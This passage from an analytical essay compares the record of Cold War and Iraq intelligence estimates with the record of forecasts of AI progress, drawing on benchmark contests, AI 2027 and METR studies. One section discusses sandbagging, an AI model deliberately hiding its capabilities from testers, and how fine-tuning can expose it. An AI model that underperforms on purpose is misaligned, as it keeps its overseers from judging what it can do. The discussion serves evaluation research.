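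The next fear was of a "missile gap" in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Until early 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviets tested one and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the agencies changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviets would deploy up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but the true number in 1961 was four.

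All the agencies had much the same evidence. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, Air Force analysts concluded that development was complete and deployment had begun. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought that the Soviets had run into technical trouble. Throughout, the Air Force gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest and most accurate. Garthoff attributes the overall exaggeration to a lack of information and to assumptions that leaned towards the worst case, which the estimators considered more prudent. Satellite photographs resolved the disagreement in 1961.

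Soviet claims were sometimes misleading and sometimes true. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that he had many missiles. But when he announced in January 1960 that his armed forces had 3.6 million men, his figure was correct and the American estimate of 4.3 million was wrong. The American services had assumed that Soviet divisions were, on average, at about 70% of full strength. When the CIA made them justify their figures, the average turned out to be about half that.

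During the same years the agencies underestimated the weapons that the Soviets aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but the Soviets eventually built 709. They expected the number of medium bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many. Garthoff attributes these errors to "mirror-imaging", meaning that American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans and assumed that Soviet planners did too. This mistake about Soviet priorities led the agencies to overestimate one kind of missile and underestimate another.

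### A decade of low estimates

After the missile gap, estimates of the ICBM force swung from far too high to far too low. The following figures from Garthoff count launchers.

| Date of estimate | Year it was for | Launchers expected | Launchers deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| June 1961 | 1964 | up to 400 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
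| October 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The agencies now had good satellite photographs, and their figures for the current year and the next were accurate. But they failed to predict what Soviet leaders would decide to build. They assumed the Soviets would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 even the Air Force, in one of its regular dissents, expected only 600 to 900 launchers by 1970.

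In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) counted errors of this kind in 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers. He took the predictions from the American Defense Secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1971 and compared them with what the Soviets later deployed. He left out predictions that covered only launchers already under construction. In the second part of the article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, he reports that the Soviets exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. The Secretaries gave no probabilities for their ranges, but if the top had been a 90th percentile, the Soviets should have exceeded it in about five cases.

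For ICBMs, the middle of the predicted range averaged 67% of the true number. Even that figure overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when the Secretaries spoke. When Wohlstetter counted only the additions, the middle of the range was a third of the true figure for ICBMs and about half for missiles on submarines. He found no sign that the forecasters learned from their mistakes. He thought public embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed them to the opposite extreme, and that they had projected an American theory of deterrence onto the Soviets.

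The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were not independent. They all concerned one country's forces over a single decade, and one wrong assumption about Soviet aims could make most of them wrong. The count also begins just after the missile gap, so it omits the largest overestimates. Wohlstetter's figures refute the popular view he was arguing against, that Americans always exaggerated Soviet forces, but they do not show that intelligence services' estimates are usually too low.

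### Team B

Garthoff argues that the low estimates of the 1960s helped cause a new alarm in the 1970s. By 1970 the Soviets had far more ICBMs than the agencies had predicted in the mid-1960s, and critics of the CIA concluded that it had misunderstood what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts known as Team B write a rival to the official estimate. Most of Team B's members already believed that the agencies were too complacent.

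Team B concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It suggested that they might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn later pointed out in a history of the exercise that the true number was 235. The team also looked for a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound. It found no evidence of one but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed it.

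Pavel Podvig writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the Soviets were adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs in the mid-1970s, and that some intelligence projections put the total at 14,000 by the mid-1980s. American officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed.

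Rival teams can still be useful. The official commission that later examined American intelligence on Iraq wanted more of them, but it criticised Team B for only ever taking a harder line than the agencies, which left the team unable to identify estimates that were already too high.

### Germ weapons and the Iraqi bomb

Western intelligence services clearly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded a secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western services were suspicious, especially after anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and some Western scientists found this plausible. Satellites, which had settled the argument over missiles, were little help because the plants looked like ordinary pharmaceutical factories.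 Western governments learned the outline of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and learned more when a deputy head of Biopreparat, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992.

American agencies also underestimated Iraq. In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had pursued several ways of enriching uranium and had been far closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, describes this discovery as humbling and a major influence on later estimates.

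During the 1990s the agencies were fairly careful. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and admitted in 1997 that they could not tell whether that period had already begun. At the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a new programme. In 2001 they found that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they were for rockets.

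In the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, all but one of the agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They also concluded that it had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear work in 1991. They found no stockpile of biological weapons and no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

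### How one error led to the other

The commission traced part of the 2002 error to the surprise of 1991. Officials later recalled that analysts had feared another one. Iraq had fooled them once, so they took signs of innocence as signs of better concealment. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and they matched the dimensions and alloy of tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA called this explanation a likely cover story. When several informants told American officers that Iraq had no banned weapons left, the officers suspected disinformation.

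The analysts had reversed the burden of proof. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a reliable, very well-placed source could have convinced them that Iraq had no programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had also found that analysts may have assumed Iraq still had any weapon it could not prove it had destroyed. It thought they had also failed to allow for old weapons decaying in storage.

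Failing to find evidence of a weapons programme should never make the programme seem more likely. An empty search lowers the probability by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a programme if one existed. The same applies to a test that finds no sign of a capability in an AI model. Skilled concealment makes an empty search weaker evidence that there is no programme, and perfect concealment would leave the probability unchanged.

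The commission also found that analysts built judgements on top of one another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three steps, and each has a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a 34% chance. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme. Then an informant known as Curveball made up a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and those analysts changed their minds because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

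Another error arose when the agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in 2001 and 2002. Analysts who did not know how much the coverage had grown saw more activity at ammunition depots and took it as a sign that Iraq was producing and moving chemical weapons. Much of the apparent increase may have come from the larger number of photographs.

The commission blamed the analysts for treating a reasonable hypothesis as a presumption and for not telling their readers how thin the evidence was. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, or think that better analysis would necessarily have reached the truth. It found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those judgements. The Carnegie Endowment, however, thought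 the sudden shift in the 2002 estimate suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers' views had influenced the estimate.

### Whether the famous errors are typical

Historians remember the estimates whose errors led to a war or a panic. To find out how often intelligence services are wrong, and in which direction, researchers have to collect estimates without selecting for failures.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has studied American estimates of nuclear programmes, and he published a journal article on the subject with Adam Mount in 2014. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper on the same question, catalogued and compared failures across many countries. It described the American record as uneven, with estimates overstating some countries' progress and understating that of others. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that Montgomery saw the missing Iraqi weapons as part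 of a decades-long pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. On this evidence, overestimates like the one of Iraq in 2002 were more typical than underestimates like the one of Stalin's bomb.

One reason analysts overestimate nuclear proliferation may be that many countries could build a bomb but few decide to. An analyst who judges a country by its reactors, scientists and imports will therefore predict too many nuclear weapons. American assessments may also have become more accurate over time. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores them country by country and examines several possible explanations for an improvement.

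Intelligence estimates have improved, but some are still wrong. According to a report discussed in Good Authority, officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea tested its first ICBM in July 2017, six months after he took office.

The most thorough count concerns a different kind of judgement. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what actually happened. The forecasts came from two teams that covered the Middle East and Africa for government leaders, according to Yirka (2014) in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Each forecast had a numerical probability attached to its wording. In one example, reported in Policy Options,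 analysts thought it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months.

Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not, and that their probabilities were well calibrated. Senior analysts made this distinction better than junior ones. Where the analysts erred in their probabilities, they were mostly underconfident.

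These results count against the idea that intelligence analysts are generally poor forecasters, but they are less informative about estimates of hidden weapons. The Canadian analysts were mostly predicting events that would become public within months, so they could learn from their errors. Many of the questions also probably had an easy answer, such as that a peace would last a little longer. Analysts estimating a secret arsenal may wait ten years for the truth or never learn it, so they can be badly calibrated on such estimates even if they are well calibrated on events that soon become public.

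### The argument over worst-case analysis

Garthoff, who had helped write the CIA's estimates of the Soviet Union, thought that the agencies had taken on someone else's decision about whether the United States should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Officials never asked this question directly, and the estimators often answered it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance. The right percentile to report depends on how much worse one error is than the other, but the estimators stated neither the percentile they used nor how bad they thought each error would be.

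The habit produced warnings that nobody could prove wrong. Between 1946 and 1952, the agencies wrote a series of papers on what the Soviets could do in a hypothetical war, usually set 18 months to two years ahead. As time passed and no war came, they postponed the date by the same interval. The papers did not estimate how likely a Soviet attack was.

In a 1978 essay on why intelligence failures are inevitable, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that using worst-case analysis to prevent surprise has side effects. A country that acts on every warning will spend a great deal of money and may provoke its rival. Its people will also stop reacting to warnings if they keep proving false. For example, Israel mobilised some of its forces in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, then hesitated to mobilise again before it was attacked that October.

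Garthoff added that the Soviets would respond to American policy, so an exaggerated estimate could help bring about the threat it described. Policy could also keep a forecast from coming true. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviets might build up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. The two countries then signed a treaty, and by 1974 they had agreed on a limit of 100 each. Nobody can say whether the original figure would have been too high without negotiations.

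Wohlstetter disagreed with those who blamed worst-case thinking for the arms race, pointing out that a high estimate can discourage spending. Robert McNamara, as Defense Secretary, had argued against a large missile defence for American cities because the Soviets could build enough missiles to overwhelm it. Low estimates can encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because its experts did not expect to face ICBMs before the late 1960s. If Wohlstetter is right, an assessor cannot assume that a deliberately high estimate will make decision makers more careful, because they may decide that precautions are useless against so large a threat.

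The Iraq commission criticised the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate for not warning readers that it leaned towards the worst case. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned this way because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That was a sensible way to decide whether soldiers needed protective suits. But officials also used the estimate in deciding whether to go to war, and for that they needed to know how likely it was that the weapons existed. The commission contrasted the estimate with a CIA paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which openly described its approach as an aggressive search for connections.

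### Words, numbers and reasons

An estimate can mislead readers even when the people who wrote it know what they mean. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners gave the operation about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Zeckhauser and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general responsible for the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed within three days.

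Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, found that people understood the same expression of likelihood very differently. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When an official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had thought them much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixing the meaning of such words, so that "probable" would mean about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%, but many analysts resisted.

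Vague wording also makes it hard to check later how good an estimate was. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, compared American intelligence reports with a market in which members of the intelligence services bet on the same events. Because the reports gave few numbers, the researchers asked analysts to read them and supply the probabilities the wording implied. A reply, *Too Soon to Tell If the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports*, pointed out that these figures closely tracked the readers' own opinions. The readers may have interpreted the vague words to fit what they already believed, as Kennedy may have done.

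Numerical forecasts from a large tournament on world politics became less accurate when Friedman, Zeckhauser and colleagues rounded them to the few broad categories that words allow. The forecasters' finer distinctions had therefore contained real information, which counts against analysts' frequent objection that a number gives a false impression of precision. The tournament's questions had clear outcomes within about a year, so the result is weaker support for giving exact figures about a secret arsenal. A range such as "between 20% and 40%" would still have given Kennedy more information than "a fair chance".

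Analysts should also give the basis for a probability. The phrase "moderate confidence" in the 2002 estimate could refer to how likely it was that Iraq had a nuclear programme, or to how good the evidence was. The Iraq commission found that readers did not understand such terms well. The estimate did say that analysts knew less about Iraq's nuclear work than they had before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that the programme was under way. Friedman and Zeckhauser have argued elsewhere that analysts should describe uncertainty, rather than try to eliminate it, by setting out the plausible possibilities and the probability of each.

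This remedy has limits. The analysts who misjudged Stalin's bomb explained their assumptions carefully and warned readers that their estimates were educated guesses, but they kept the uranium assumption even when the calcium shipments contradicted it. Writing down an assumption is most useful when someone is assigned to look for evidence against it. Ranges can also be too wide to help. In 1970, after years of low estimates, the agencies estimated that the future Soviet ICBM force would number 1,350 to 2,100. The range included the eventual figure of 1,601, but Garthoff considered it too broad to be much use.

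### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like these analysts, outsiders assessing an undisclosed AI model have to rely on indirect evidence, such as chip purchases, which are used to estimate hidden computing power. Iraq's aluminium tubes show how evidence from purchases can mislead. Nearly every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and most concluded that this was their purpose. Similarly, a company that buys enough chips to train a very strong model has shown only that it could train one.

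The comparison is much weaker for a model that testers can run. American analysts could not go back to 1990 and search Iraq again with better methods, and only an invasion showed that their 2002 estimate was wrong. A tester who doubts a low score can retest the same model the next day with better elicitation. Because testers can measure the elicitation gap directly, past intelligence errors are a poor guide to how much latent capability to allow for. Testers do need to record how much effort they put into elicitation. If a new model gets a better harness than the old one did, some of its higher score may come from the harness, just as some of Iraq's apparent activity came from analysts having more photographs.

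A model that sandbags hides its ability, which gives testers part of the problem that weapons analysts faced. A tester who takes every low score as proof of sandbagging would be reasoning as the analysts did about Iraq, and no result could then show that the model lacks the ability. But unlike the analysts, the tester can run an experiment, training a copy of the model on the task. If the copy's score jumps after very little training, that would suggest the model already had the ability.

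In the 1960s, the intelligence agencies counted existing Soviet missile launchers well but misjudged how many more the Soviets would decide to build. Their errors are more relevant to forecasts of the models that companies will train in the next few years than to tests of a model that already exists.

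## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

A forecast of AI progress is easy to check if it names a measurable result and a date. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts and scored them, usually within one to three years. Forecasters in the first contests badly underestimated how well models would do on tests. Later forecasters overestimated some results and underestimated others.

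Most of the forecasts were about the best published score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An assessor cannot use them to determine how capable a particular model is. But the size of their errors gives some idea of how wide a range of capabilities to allow for when planning tests for the next model.

### Mathematics problems and exams

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had compiled, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 forecast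 was.

*AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reported that a model had scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark by the first deadline. On MMLU, the best model scored about 68%, while the forecasters had expected 57.1%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Models improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

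Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the error on MMLU but does not explain the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without the limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

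The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that few people had tried to do well on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, and that scores on an older language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that scores will still be low a year later.

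Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year by listing the ways models might improve and estimating how much each would add. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at his 66th percentile. He wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the public forecasting site Metaculus had done about as well as he had, while the Hypermind forecasters had again put almost no probability on the MMLU result. He had previously thought that AI experts were even worse at forecasting AI progress than professional forecasters, but he now thought they could do well if they wrote down numbers and had some incentive to be right. He admitted that the experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at it than the rest.

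One contest participant said he skipped the MMLU question because he had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. Some of the other forecasters' error therefore came from not knowing how well an existing model had scored. Forecasting the best published score partly means forecasting what companies will reveal, so an outsider can be surprised even in a year when researchers make little progress.

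### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on earlier questions. By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results.

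| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities of doing at least that well, all four results were better than either group's central estimate. The three benchmark results would be within the superforecasters' 95th percentile, but the Olympiad result would be above it.

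The superforecasters erred on MATH partly because they misjudged what models could already do. Steinhardt noted that in the tournament's first stage their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, because they had not taken account of the model that had just reached 50%. Some may have run out of time to update their forecasts.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than there was, so a general doubt about new technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term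 risks to humanity, so the scores don't show whose views on those risks are right.

Four results are a small sample, and they were not independent, because anyone who underestimated large language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all four. The missile forecasts of the 1960s were not independent either.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress by the time they made predictions for 2025. The publication AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of them recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

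| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
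| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath median was almost perfect, probably partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. On Cybench, some participants reasoned that companies would not want to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others assumed that the tasks were hard without checking how fast scores were rising.

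The participants were furthest off on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Epoch AI calculated that someone who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

The survey's participants also forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. Participants gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it also did. Many had doubted that models would give novices much useful help. Epoch AI adds that another study in 2025 found that superforecasters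 and biology experts drastically underestimated such help.

OpenAI decides these ratings, though, so participants who gave a low probability may have underestimated the models or OpenAI's caution.

### AI 2027 and the forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. In February 2026, the group assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half speed. The overall figure was about 0.65.

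That figure depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred to average by category because it thought computing power was a less important sign of progress. That is reasonable, but the group already knew the results when it chose the method.

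The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October, a level the scenario had AI companies reaching in June. The time horizon for coding tasks at 80% success was growing 1.04 times as fast as predicted by the forecasting model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown in the group's published chart, which contained an error.

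The group also marked itself down on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes research. After seeing new evidence, it had lowered its estimate of what uplift was in early 2025, so even the starting point of its forecast was too high. A member of the AI Futures Project later suggested that this revision arguably made the grade too harsh, since uplift rose during 2025 and nobody could measure its level well.

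Other forecasters also expected too much in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. That month, he acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that they had not. He estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up but without the large jump he had considered possible.

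In 2026 forecasts instead underestimated progress. In January Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

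Her January forecast may never get a fair score. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were only estimates. She relied more on the fact that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from Redwood Research, describes a similar change of mind, from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting a good deal faster progress.

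In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and runs the time-horizon measurements, published a report on research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. He considers this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, in which uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026.

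Uplift counts only AI's contribution, while METR's estimate of a doubled pace also includes any effect of higher spending. If spending explains much of the acceleration, as some economists argue, uplift at Anthropic is still below 1.9. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

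Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, responded that the "intelligence explosion" would apparently happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His group had moved its expected dates later during 2025. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complained that many people were changing their forecasts because of one report when they should have done so months earlier. These reversals resemble those in the American missile estimates.

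### Developers who expected AI to save them time

Between February and June 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced programmers who worked on open-source software. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

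METR's study is among the clearest cases of people overestimating a practical effect of AI, because it compared similar tasks done with and without AI, and the programmers were predicting the effect on their own work. But it covers only programmers using early-2025 tools on software they already knew well.

METR started a second experiment that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimate for the new programmers was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. The first also includes the 24% cut that the programmers had expected in the earlier trial, so their forecast may have been about a year early.

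METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of which programmers and tasks were missing from it. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that he thought AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers who refused gave up less money. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

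These losses probably removed the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR thinks its figures understate the benefit, though it can't say by how much. Some programmers reported very large gains, but the first trial had shown that such reports can be badly wrong.

### Ramez Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used figures published by OpenAI and Google about AI agents doing research tasks for their own staff, and calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

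He compared these with time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and a rise of about five points has accompanied a doubling of the time horizon. Extrapolating on this basis gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or about nine hours and six hours. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high by this comparison. He also found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October.

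Naam acknowledged that some gap is to be expected, because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and someone who already knows the software can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap is only three- or fourfold. A horizon that doubles every four months would close that gap in about eight months, and a 33-fold gap in 20. Naam would answer that horizons for real work are not doubling that fast.

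The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) only partly support him on this. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had begun to give them easier work.

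Naam's slow growth is in the horizon measured at 80% success, where failures unrelated to task length matter more. If one request in ten is impossible, agents must complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests, and a small change in the proportion of impossible requests will move the horizon a long way. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

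The success rate an assessor should use depends on the question. A company replacing a researcher needs an agent that nearly always succeeds, but a criminal who can try an attack 20 times may be satisfied with an agent that succeeds 23% of the time. Naam's low figures are therefore more reassuring about research automation than about misuse.

His comparison challenges the inference from success on tasks like METR's to success at work. It doesn't show that AI 2027's time-horizon forecast was wrong, because that forecast was for such tasks. The critic Nathan Witkin had attacked the same inference in *Against the METR graph*, partly by quoting METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic: computers can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

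METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where they had to use judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful. These results support Naam's view that benchmarks leave out hard parts of the job, and they also suggest that progress has not stopped.

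In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania cited Naam's chart against a critic who had inferred from rising benchmark scores that very powerful AI was near. The best evidence for the critic's view is METR's report on Anthropic. Naam hardly used Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail than OpenAI.

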